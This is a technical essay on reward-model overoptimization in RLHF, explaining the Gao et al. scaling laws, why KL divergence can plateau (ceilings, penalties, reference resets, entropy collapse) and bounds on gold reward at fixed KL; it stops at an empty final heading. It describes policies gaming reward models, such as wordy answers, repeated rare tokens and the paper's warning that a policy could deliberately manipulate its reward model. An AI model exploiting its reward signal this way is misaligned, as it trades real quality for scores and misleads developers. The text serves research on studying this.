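# Forecasting reward-model overoptimization when KL divergence stops growing: steps, compute, queries or entropy

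## Reward overoptimization and the use of KL divergence to measure it

Reward-model overoptimization is a failure of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers use to train language models to give answers that people prefer. It occurs when a developer trains a model against an automatic estimate of answer quality for so long that the estimate keeps rising while the actual quality falls. The standard chart of the effect, from 2022, plots quality against Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence, or KL), which measures how far the trained model is from its starting point.

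In long training runs, KL divergence can stop growing while training continues. To forecast quality later in the run, the 2022 chart then needs a different horizontal axis: the number of training steps, the compute used, the number of responses the reward model has scored, or the randomness left in the model's choices.

### Reward models, proxy reward and gold reward

People cannot grade every response that a training run produces. Developers therefore ask people to judge a smaller number and train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the judgments. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this method at OpenAI to teach GPT-3-style models to summarize Reddit posts. Their labelers saw a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The reward model was itself a language model, with an extra output layer that turns a post x and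 a summary y into a single number r(x, y). The researchers trained it to minimize

loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The gap between two summaries' scores thus estimates the log-odds that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring one. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance and a gap of 2 to an 88% chance. Only gaps matter, so researchers can set the zero point anywhere.

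Reinforcement learning then trains the model that generates the responses, called the policy. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. These experiments usually use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small.

The proxy reward is the reward-model score that training optimizes, and the gold reward is the score that stands for true quality. Overoptimization occurs when proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does get better at earning a high score, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality. His examples include wordy, confident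 answers that are no more helpful, and rare tokens (word pieces) that a policy repeats because they raise the score.

Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimization using human judges. They trained several policies against one reward model, varying the amount of optimization, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

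### KL divergence and best-of-n

To put "lightly" and "hard" on a scale, researchers measure how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood at the start of reinforcement learning. For a trained policy π and a reference policy π_ref,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), over responses y sampled from π.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

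Suppose that a policy can give only two responses, A and B. The reference policy picks each half of the time, and training changes the probabilities to 90% for A and 10% for B. The KL divergence is 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. If the reference policy had instead given A only 1% of the time and training had raised it to 50%, the divergence would be 1.61 nats. Making a rare response common adds much more KL than shifting probability among responses that were already common. Real responses contain many tokens, and their log-ratios add up, so an average of 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens gives 20 nats.

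Developers often penalize the policy for this movement. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty, a multiple of the log-ratio, from the reward. They wanted the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and to keep its outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

Best-of-n sampling also optimizes against a reward model, but without training the policy. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this, let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. For the best of n draws, the density is n·u^(n−1). The KL is the log of the ratio of these densities, averaged over best-of-n draws. This equals log n plus (n − 1)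 times the average of log u, and that average is −1/n. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000, so drawing sixty times as many responses adds about four nats.

Beirami and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true KL divergence. With the 50/50 two-response policy, the best of four draws is the better response 15 times in 16. The true KL is then 0.46 nats, but the formula gives 0.64, which is too high because the four draws can include duplicates. Duplicates are rare in long free-form text, so the formula is close for such text.

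### The synthetic experiment of 2022

Measuring gold reward in fine detail takes many quality judgments, which would be expensive to collect from human labelers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the gold model. It labeled pairs of responses to the same prompt, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They generated 100,000 of these synthetic comparisons, held out 10% for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

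The policies were GPT-3-series models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, that the researchers had fine-tuned on human demonstrations. They optimized against the proxies using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the outputs with the gold model, which they did not use for optimization. In most PPO runs they set the KL penalty to zero. They shifted all scores so that the initial policy averages 0 and rescaled the gold scores to unit variance. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

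The setup measures the gap between the proxy and gold models, but not any gap between the gold model and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues consider this omission its main limitation. They also acknowledge that results from a synthetic gold model might not carry over to human judges, for instance because reward models may share errors.

### Two fitted laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. With R for gold reward, they found

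- for best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R(0) is zero by definition. The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. The researchers found these formulas by trying various shapes and keeping the ones that fitted, rather than by deriving them from a theory. They then checked the formulas on larger divergences than they had used for fitting.

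Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The caption to the paper's chart of predicted maximum scores gives α/2β, which is the location of the peak, not its height.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. This is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its height is βe^(α/β − 1). The curve crosses zero at d = e^(α/β).

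| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Peak at | d = α/2β | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Height of peak | α²/4β | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| Back to zero at | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |
| KL at zero ÷ KL at peak | 4 | e² ≈ 7.4 |

The last row does not depend on the coefficients. Under the reinforcement-learning law, the gain falls to zero at more than seven times the KL at the peak. This decline is slower than under the best-of-n law, where the gain reaches zero at four times the KL at the peak.

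The exponential in the reinforcement-learning column makes forecasts sensitive to small changes in the coefficients. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak lies at d = 4.5, or about 20 nats, with a gold reward of 1.8. Lowering β by 10%, to 0.36, moves the peak to 35 nats. The same change would raise the KL of a best-of-n peak by less than 25%. A modest error in fitting β can therefore make the predicted turning point of a training run badly wrong, even while KL is still growing as it should.

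The reinforcement-learning law also has an infinite slope at the origin, because log d goes to minus infinity as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues say that the law likely does not hold there. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the new curve extrapolated substantially worse, so they kept the original formula, which worked at larger d.

### What α and β are taken to mean

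The interpretation starts from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished several ways this can happen, and Gao and colleagues matched two of them to the coefficients.

One is noise, where the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus an independent random error. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for high gold reward and partly for positive errors. If the gold reward and the error are normally distributed, the expected gold gain is the proxy gain times Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(error)). With equal variances, a proxy gain of 2 brings an expected gold gain of 1. Proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d in these experiments, so the researchers interpreted the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount lost to noise.

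Noise of this sort makes gold reward rise more slowly but cannot make it fall. Gao and colleagues suggest that the fall comes from the reward model's behavior on unfamiliar text. For example, the reward model may have learned to reward length because longer answers were always better in its training data. Optimization could then push the policy toward answers longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. They expect failures of this kind to account for most of β.

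The fits are at least consistent with that reading. As the proxies grew, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. In the formula, a smaller β moves the peak further out and, whenever α is larger than β, makes it higher, as one would hope for from a more robust reward model. This is still an interpretation, because no experiment in the paper separates the effect of the noise from that of the unfamiliar text. The paper also warns that a policy able to manipulate its reward model deliberately could invalidate the scaling laws, and that the models it tested were too weak to show this.

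### Why KL, and where it gives out

KL had practical advantages as the horizontal axis. In the unpenalized runs it rose steadily throughout training, so each stage of a run had a different KL. Within a single optimization method, the coefficients varied smoothly with proxy size, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) noticed that reward grew almost linearly in √KL in their runs at Anthropic, and explained why. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, while average reward moves in proportion to the change itself. In the two-response example, moving the probability from 50% to 55% gives a KL of 0.005 nats, and moving it from 50% to 60% gives 0.020 nats, four times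 as much for twice the shift. Reward should therefore rise linearly with √KL as long as the policy stays near its starting point.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later derived the square root in a different way in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They modeled the gold rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and proved that a policy limited to a KL divergence of K nats can gain at most σ√(2K). That is two standard deviations for two nats and four for eight. A second limit depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and grows only as √(log M). Beyond that limit, more KL divergence guarantees no further gain. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) fitted the results well, although log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. The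 experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and trained no policies, so the work does not cover long training runs.

Researchers who train policies have not always plotted overoptimization against KL divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing policies against reward models that output their judgments as text, and tracked the ratings of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge over training steps. The KL records they kept came partly from smoothed exports, and they chose not to draw a quantitative KL frontier from them.

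Gao and colleagues had doubts about KL from the beginning. A policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which raises KL without changing either score, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior a great deal while adding very little KL. They accepted KL as a measure within one method but advised against using it to compare different methods.

The harder problem arises when KL stops growing while training continues, as it did in their runs with a stronger KL penalty. Gold reward also leveled off early in those runs, so they could treat the penalty as a form of early stopping, and the chart still worked. But the formula predicts that gold reward stops changing whenever KL does, whether or not that is true. The rate of change of gold reward over training time is R′(d) multiplied by the rate of change of d. Once d is constant, this product is zero for any α and β, so the forecast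 for ten thousand steps past that point is the same as the forecast for one. If gold reward does change during those steps, the measurements form a vertical line at a single value of d, and no function of d can fit them.

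## Why KL divergence stops growing

A flat KL curve can have four causes. KL may have reached a hard ceiling, a value it cannot exceed. A penalty on KL may be holding it at a plateau. The developers may be periodically replacing the reference policy, which resets the logged KL to zero each time. Or the policy's responses may have lost their variety, leaving no differences between them for training to reinforce.

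The right forecast depends on why KL divergence stopped growing. If the reference policy was replaced, the 2022 chart may still be usable, because the distance to the starting model is still growing even though the logged KL divergence doesn't show it. If the policy has stopped changing, gold reward has stopped changing too, and a forecast that extends a trend over further training steps will wrongly predict more change.

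### The hard ceiling

For a single prompt, the definition of KL splits into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log(1/π_ref(y)) − H(π), over responses y sampled from π.

The surprisal of a response under the reference policy is log(1/π_ref(y)). It is 0.69 nats for a response that the reference policy gives half of the time and 4.6 nats for one that it gives 1% of the time. KL divergence is the average surprisal of the trained policy's responses minus H(π), the trained policy's entropy over whole responses. Entropy is never negative, so KL cannot exceed the average surprisal, which cannot exceed the largest surprisal among the responses the policy can give. A policy would reach this limit only by giving the reference policy's least likely response every time.

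Training for reward usually leaves KL divergence below its theoretical maximum. It favors the response with the highest proxy reward, so in practice the limit on KL divergence is that response's surprisal under the reference policy.

Best-of-n sampling from the 50/50 two-response policy illustrates the ceiling. The worse response is selected only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* gives the true KL as log 2 − h(1/2ⁿ), where h(p) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. This is 0.685 nats at n = 10 and never exceeds log 2, or 0.693. The standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 1.40 nats at n = 10 and rises without limit. A chart with the formula on its horizontal axis would show optimization continuing long after the selected response had stopped changing.

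The ceiling rises with the number of possible responses. If L responses are equally likely, the ceiling is log L, which is 2.3 nats for 10 responses, 4.6 for 100, 6.9 for 1,000 and 9.2 for 10,000. In numerical tests by Beirami and colleagues, the true KL leveled off when n was about as large as L. By then the n draws usually include the best response, and further draws mostly repeat earlier ones.

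The formula remains an upper bound in all these cases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the proof to reward models that give several responses the same score and to infinite sets of responses. The formula is exact, and KL divergence has no ceiling, if there are infinitely many responses, each has its own score, and the scores vary continuously.

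For a finite set of responses, the formula's error depends on how likely duplicates are. If no response has a reference probability above δ, the formula overstates KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is accurate when n²δ is much less than 1. With δ at one in a million, this bound is 0.02 nats at n = 100 and 2 nats at n = 1,000. The formula can also be accurate when n²δ is far above 1. For 10,000 equally likely responses and n = 1,000, the bound is 200 nats, but the actual error is below a thousandth of a nat.

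Beirami and colleagues also proposed a corrected estimator. Let ε be the reference probability of the response that best-of-n selected, and let q = (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance that n draws would all miss that response. The estimate is

q·[log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/ε).

If the response is so rare that n draws would almost certainly miss it, the estimate is close to the old formula. If n draws would almost certainly include it, the estimate is close to log(1/ε), the surprisal of the response. For the two-response policy at n = 4, the estimate is 0.50 nats, while the true value is 0.46 and the old formula gives 0.64. The researchers conjecture that the estimator's average is never below the true KL. They have not proved it, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests.

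The correction matters for some ordinary prompts. The researchers tested four prompts on Gemma 9B, a Google language model. For questions with few likely answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20. KL averaged over a mixed set of prompts can therefore grow more slowly because KL on the short factual questions has reached its ceiling, even while KL on the open-ended prompts is still growing.

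KL can level off below its ceiling and later start growing again. Beirami and colleagues constructed a best-of-n example with five possible responses, in which the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. KL levels off near 1.4 nats, the surprisal of the second-best response. Once n approaches 10,000, the draws begin to include the best response, and KL grows again toward 9.2 nats. In a second constructed example, with 200 responses, KL levels off twice and resumes growing at n of about 1,000 and about 100,000. Reinforcement learning could produce the same pattern if a policy first sampled a rare, high-scoring kind of answer late in training. However, both examples use best-of-n, and Beirami and colleagues chose them to show the effect.

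### How high the ceiling is for long responses

The surprisal of a response is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. Token probabilities are usually above zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that their product over a long sequence can be extremely small.

If a policy always gives the same response, its KL divergence from the reference policy equals the surprisal of that response under the reference policy. For a 300-token response with an average surprisal of 1 nat per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 37%, the KL is 300 nats. If the text were much more predictable, with a typical token probability of 74%, the KL would still be 90 nats.

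The hard ceiling is higher still. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³⁰⁰ possible strings of 300 tokens, and at least one has a reference probability no greater than 1/100,000³⁰⁰. The ceiling is therefore at least 300 × log 100,000, or about 3,450 nats, although a policy at that point would produce gibberish.

Best-of-n can't reach these values in practice, since 300 nats would take around 10¹³⁰ draws. Reinforcement learning can reach a much higher KL than best-of-n, but if its KL settles at 20 or 50 nats on responses of this length, something in the objective or the training dynamics very likely stopped it before it reached the hard ceiling.

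### Plateaus from a penalty or a target

The most common such cause is the KL penalty. With penalty coefficient λ (written this way to keep it apart from the β of the gold-reward laws), training maximizes

average proxy reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reference policy has zero KL, so its value on this objective is just its average proxy reward. The best policy must do at least as well:

proxy reward of the best policy − λ × KL ≥ proxy reward of the reference policy.

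Rearranging gives

KL ≤ (gain in proxy reward) / λ.

If the proxy gain is 3 and λ is 0.05, KL at the optimum is at most 60 nats, well below the 300 nats of the example above. The same limit applies during training to any policy that scores at least as high as the reference policy on the penalized objective.

The optimal policy π gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/λ). This shifts the reference policy toward high-scoring responses, and a smaller λ shifts it further. For this policy, the gain divided by λ equals KL(π ‖ π_ref) plus the reverse KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), so the limit exceeds KL(π ‖ π_ref) by exactly the reverse KL.

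If proxy rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the gain is 1/λ and KL is 1/(2λ²), half of what the limit allows. With λ = 0.25, the gain is 4 and KL stops growing at 8 nats. Halving λ quadruples the plateau to 32 nats. Real reward distributions have thinner or fatter tails, but the example shows why modest changes to the penalty can have a large effect on the plateau.

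The stronger penalties produced such plateaus in Gao and colleagues' PPO runs. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew about linearly. PPO itself restrains each update relative to a recent policy rather than the starting one, which slows the growth of KL but does not cap it.

Developers can instead set the level directly, which Mroueh writes as maximizing reward subject to KL ≤ Δ. The solution has the same tilted form, with the strength of the tilt set so that KL equals Δ. Because the developer chose Δ, the height of a plateau there gives no information about the reward model.

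A KL penalty can hold a policy in place, in both theory and practice. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyzes a simplified planning task and finds that, with a KL penalty, training has a stable point near the starting model. This preserves some variety in the model's outputs but can hinder learning if the starting model is weak. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), in which NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU-hours, reports that the KL term may come to dominate the loss as training goes on, making policy updates smaller and smaller. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that this stall begins at a few hundred steps in standard runs. These runs used rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, so they provide evidence about KL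 but little about reward-model overoptimization.

NVIDIA's KL coefficient was only 0.0001. For a reward between 0 and 1, the inequality would allow a KL of up to 10,000 nats, so it cannot explain the stall. It also does not apply directly to NVIDIA's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Because of this rescaling, the coefficient does not set a fixed trade-off between the original reward and KL.

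Some developers also average the penalty over tokens. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalytic materials, averages the log-ratio over the length of the response, which divides the effective penalty by T for a response of T tokens. A proxy gain of 3 and a coefficient of 0.05 would then allow 60 nats per token, or 18,000 nats over 300 tokens, which is too high to be a practical limit. Two runs with the same coefficient can therefore plateau at very different KL values, or one may not plateau at all.

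### Reference resets

The NVIDIA researchers sometimes replaced the reference policy with a recent version of the trained policy, especially when validation scores fell or stopped improving. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar replacement at fixed intervals. Each reset returns the measured KL to zero because the policy and its reference are then identical. The logged KL therefore repeatedly rises and resets without exceeding a certain level, even though the policy may be moving further from its starting point in every stage.

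*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the combined effect of the stages. If every stage reaches its optimum, each one multiplies the policy's probabilities by e^(r/λ) and rescales them to sum to 1. After k stages the factor is e^(kr/λ), the same as from a single run with penalty λ/k against the original model. The limit on KL to the original model therefore rises to k times the total proxy gain divided by λ.

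With normally distributed rewards of standard deviation 1 and λ = 1, KL to the latest reference climbs to 0.5 nats in every stage. After five stages, KL to the original model is 12.5 nats, 25 times the highest value in the log. The values of d add across stages, so five stages of 0.71 each give 3.54. Gao and colleagues assumed the same additivity when they considered the effect of retraining the reward model several times during a run.

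Real stages may end before they reach the optimum, so the total can differ from this sum. A forecaster can instead keep a copy of the original model and measure KL against it, as Ackermann and colleagues did when they plotted gold reward. If that KL is still rising, it can serve as the extrapolation axis, provided the curve comes from runs with resets.

### Loss of exploration

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing the rewards of its responses to the same prompt. If the responses all earn the same reward, the comparison gives no direction for an update. This happens when the policy becomes nearly deterministic, which researchers call entropy collapse.

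Suppose a policy chooses between two responses, picking the better one with probability p, and training adjusts the log-odds of this choice. The gradient of the average reward is then p(1 − p) times the reward gap. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.999, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.001, so updates become 250 times smaller. Meanwhile, KL approaches the surprisal of the better response under the reference policy. If the reference policy gave that response 1% of the time, KL levels off at 4.6 nats.

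Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a general version in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For a given prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the length of the response and on how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. If the standard deviation falls a thousandfold, the bound falls a hundredfold. The bound holds however low the average reward is, so a policy can get stuck far from the best response. A similar bound applies to PPO.

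The gradient is also small when a policy gives many different answers that all earn about the same score. Razin and colleagues found such low reward variation on many prompts in three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined, using pretrained GPT-2 and T5 models. They thought near-deterministic policies were unlikely to be a problem for language models, whose output distributions are rarely so concentrated.

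Their judgment applies better to the start of training than to long runs. *Benefits and Pitfalls* finds that, without a KL penalty, output diversity declines continuously during training. The NVIDIA researchers call entropy collapse a key challenge in prolonged training and report that a higher sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, only delayed it. They also left out prompts on which the model always succeeded or always failed, since these provide no learning signal.

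The stall may be less complete with a learned reward model. Reward models give continuous scores, so different responses rarely tie. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so it can turn tiny score differences into full-sized updates, which may follow noise in the reward model more than real differences in quality. Updates vanish only when all the sampled responses have the same score, as identical responses do.

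### Telling the causes apart in a training log

Before interpreting a flat KL curve, researchers should check that the logged value is summed over the whole response, not averaged per token. If average KL per token falls from 0.05 to 0.04 nats while responses lengthen from 200 to 400 tokens, the per-token curve drops by a fifth, but KL per response rises from 10 to 16 nats.

The measured KL divergence is also an estimate, because there are too many possible responses to sum over. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method of averaging the log-ratio over sampled responses. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 10 nats, a batch of 256 responses gives a standard error of about 0.6 nats, enough to hide slow growth for a while. A learning rate that has decayed to almost zero flattens every training curve, so it is worth ruling out first.

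After that, the most useful measurements are KL to the original model, policy entropy, and the standard deviation of reward across responses to the same prompt. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide to reinforcement learning on small budgets, similarly lists entropy, reward standard deviation and response length as the first things to check when entropy collapses.

| Cause | Signs in the log | Confirming check | Forecast |
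|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | Few possible responses; entropy near zero | KL equals the largest surprisal among them | KL and gold reward both stay where they are |
| Penalty or target | Entropy and reward variation well above zero | KL rises again in a copy of the run with a weaker penalty or higher target | KL stays flat; gold reward needs another axis |
| Reference resets | KL drops to zero at each reset | KL to the original model is still rising | Use KL to the original model |
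| Loss of exploration | Reward variation near zero on most prompts, usually with low entropy | Repeated samples are nearly identical or earn nearly equal scores | Gold reward changes little until variation returns |

A hard ceiling and a loss of exploration can look the same, since a policy at its ceiling is also deterministic. Response length usually distinguishes them. On a multiple-choice task with four equally likely answers, the ceiling is a KL of 1.39 nats. If answers are 300 tokens long, a deterministic policy has almost certainly collapsed onto one response and no longer tries the many others, some of which may have higher rewards.

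KL can also stop growing for several reasons at once. The NVIDIA runs combined a KL penalty, reference resets and measures against entropy collapse, and the researchers changed the training data, reward and response-length limit between stages. In a run like that, a forecaster has to apply the table separately to each stretch between interventions, and preferably to each type of prompt, because average KL can stay flat while KL rises on some prompts and falls on others.

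## How far gold reward can move while KL divergence stays fixed

When a penalty or a target holds KL divergence constant, the policy and its gold reward can still change, because many different policies have the same KL divergence from the reference policy. But if very bad responses are rare enough under the reference policy, the KL value puts a lower bound on gold reward. A forecast based on any other variable, such as steps or compute, must not fall below that bound.

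### Different policies at the same KL

In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, a policy that gives A 90% of the time has the same KL, 0.368 nats, as one that gives B 90% of the time. If A has a gold reward of 1 and B has a gold reward of 0, the two policies average 0.9 and 0.1. Training would have to pass through the 50/50 mix, where KL is zero, to get from one policy to the other, so the change would be visible in the logged KL.

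When three responses are equally likely under the reference policy, the policies with a KL of 0.368 nats form a closed loop, and training can move the policy around it without changing KL. The policy can go from giving the best response 75% of the time to giving the worst 75% of the time, with the other two responses at about 12% each in both cases. If the gold rewards are 1, 0 and −1, the average falls from 0.63 to −0.63 while the KL curve stays flat.

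Gold reward can change at fixed KL in many more ways when responses are long. Gao and colleagues pointed out that some changes to a policy add KL without affecting reward. Training can replace these with changes that do affect it. Suppose style and content vary independently, so their KL adds up, and a policy has 12 nats of KL from style and 8 from content. If training undoes 4 nats of the style change and adds 4 nats of content change, KL is still 20. A KL penalty encourages this exchange when only content earns proxy reward, because the penalty applies to both. Proxy reward then rises at constant KL. Gold reward may rise or fall, depending on how well the reward model judges the new content.

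In the 2022 experiments, PPO and best-of-n produced different gold rewards at equal KL, so KL alone does not determine gold reward. Within PPO, runs with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL than runs without one, as the exchange would predict, but their gold reward was about the same. That result comes from a single pairing of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a reward model of the same size, and Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. It also doesn't establish what happens in much longer runs.

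### The limit and its proof

Write R for the gold reward of a response and μ for its average under the reference policy. Gold reward is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if, for every number t, positive or negative,

log(average of e^(t(R − μ))) ≤ t²σ²/2, over responses sampled from π_ref.

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality. For other distributions, σ is at least the standard deviation and sometimes much larger.

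The proof starts by tilting the reference policy. For any function f of the response, let π_f(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(f(y))/Z, where Z is the average of e^f under π_ref. From the definition of KL,

KL(π ‖ π_f) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (average of f under π) + log Z.

The left side is never negative, so

average of f under π ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log Z.

This is the entropy inequality. To limit a rise in gold reward, set f = t(R − μ) with t positive. The left side becomes t times the gain, and log Z is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

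gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t, and the right side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(KL/2), and their sum is σ√(2·KL).

To limit a fall, set f = −t(R − μ). The left side is now t times the loss. Changing the sign of t leaves t²σ²/2 as it was, so the remaining steps are the same. Together,

μ − σ√(2·KL) ≤ average gold reward under π ≤ μ + σ√(2·KL).

Aouad and colleagues apply this argument to gains as part of their scaling law in preference data, and Mroueh states the limit for both gains and losses. In the three-response example, σ² is 2/3 and the limit is 0.70 in either direction, slightly more than the 0.63 by which gold reward moved.

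The proof doesn't depend on how the policy was trained, so the limit holds for every training algorithm. To extend the proof to a mix of prompts, we average the gain inequality over prompts before choosing t. Here σ describes only the spread among responses to the same prompt. It excludes differences between easy and hard prompts because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives.

With σ = 1 and KL flat at 8 nats, average gold reward must lie within 4 of its starting value. If gold rewards are normally distributed, a policy can reach the floor of 4 below the start exactly by giving each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(−tR(y)). A developer would get this policy by training the model to minimize gold reward at a given KL. There is no reason to expect training on a proxy that is even roughly right to lower gold reward that far, so the floor is a worst case and a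 poor central estimate.

On the 2022 chart, the limits are two straight lines through the origin, at ±√2·σ·d. With σ = 1 and the made-up coefficients used earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reinforcement-learning law exceeds the upper line whenever KL is below 0.13 nats, so it must be wrong there. It drops below the lower line only at about 175,000 nats, so the lower limit hardly constrains the KL curve. That limit matters when a forecast extends a falling trend over steps or compute while KL stays at 8 or 20 nats, because a linear extrapolation will eventually cross it.

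The width of the range depends on the tails of the gold reward. Mroueh also covers sub-gamma distributions, whose tails lie between a normal and an exponential distribution's. They add a term c·KL, where c measures how slowly the tail thins out. For a fall in gold reward, the lower tail is the one that counts:

| Gold reward under the reference policy | Largest possible fall | Example at 8 nats |
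|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, scale σ | σ√(2·KL) | 4 for σ = 1 |
| Sub-gamma, scale σ and parameter c | σ√(2·KL) + c·KL | 8 for σ = 1, c = 0.5 |
| Confined to a scale of width b | the smaller of b and b√(KL/2) | b |
| Heavy lower tail | no limit | no limit |

On a bounded scale, such as a judge's rating from 1 to 10, the general formula stops being useful at a KL divergence of 2 nats, where it allows the rating to fall across the whole scale. Using a smaller σ, measured from the actual ratings, can keep the limit useful at higher KL divergences.

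### Heavy-tailed proxy reward

The same limit applies to proxy reward if it is sub-Gaussian. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined proxy rewards that are not sub-Gaussian. They treat proxy reward as gold reward plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the share of responses scoring above s shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ts) as s grows.

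One theorem applies when proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite average. For any target M and any ε > 0, some policy then has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε. The theorem also requires the reward to depend only on the finished text, as it does in ordinary RLHF, but it doesn't require the proxy's error to be independent of gold reward.

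The proof constructs such a policy by raising the probability of the highest-scoring responses by a small amount. Suppose the share of responses scoring above s under the reference policy is 1/s³. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000, and those responses average 1,500. Raising their combined probability to 0.5% increases the average proxy reward by 7.5, with a KL divergence of 0.072 nats. Responses scoring above a million have a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and raising it to only 0.0005% gives the same gain with a KL divergence of 0.00014 nats. If scores were normally distributed with σ = 1, a gain of 7.5 would require at least 28 nats.

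Gold reward barely moves in this example. If it is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, it can change by at most 0.38 at 0.072 nats and by at most 0.017 at 0.00014 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that if gold reward is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference policy's average as KL goes to zero. Heavy-tailed error thus decouples proxy reward from gold reward, but the lower bound on gold reward still holds because its proof doesn't depend on the proxy.

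The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. A run that samples ten million responses will probably never draw a one-in-a-billion response unless the policy has already drifted toward it. Kwa and colleagues also say the outcome depends on the training dynamics.

### Gold reward under a KL cap

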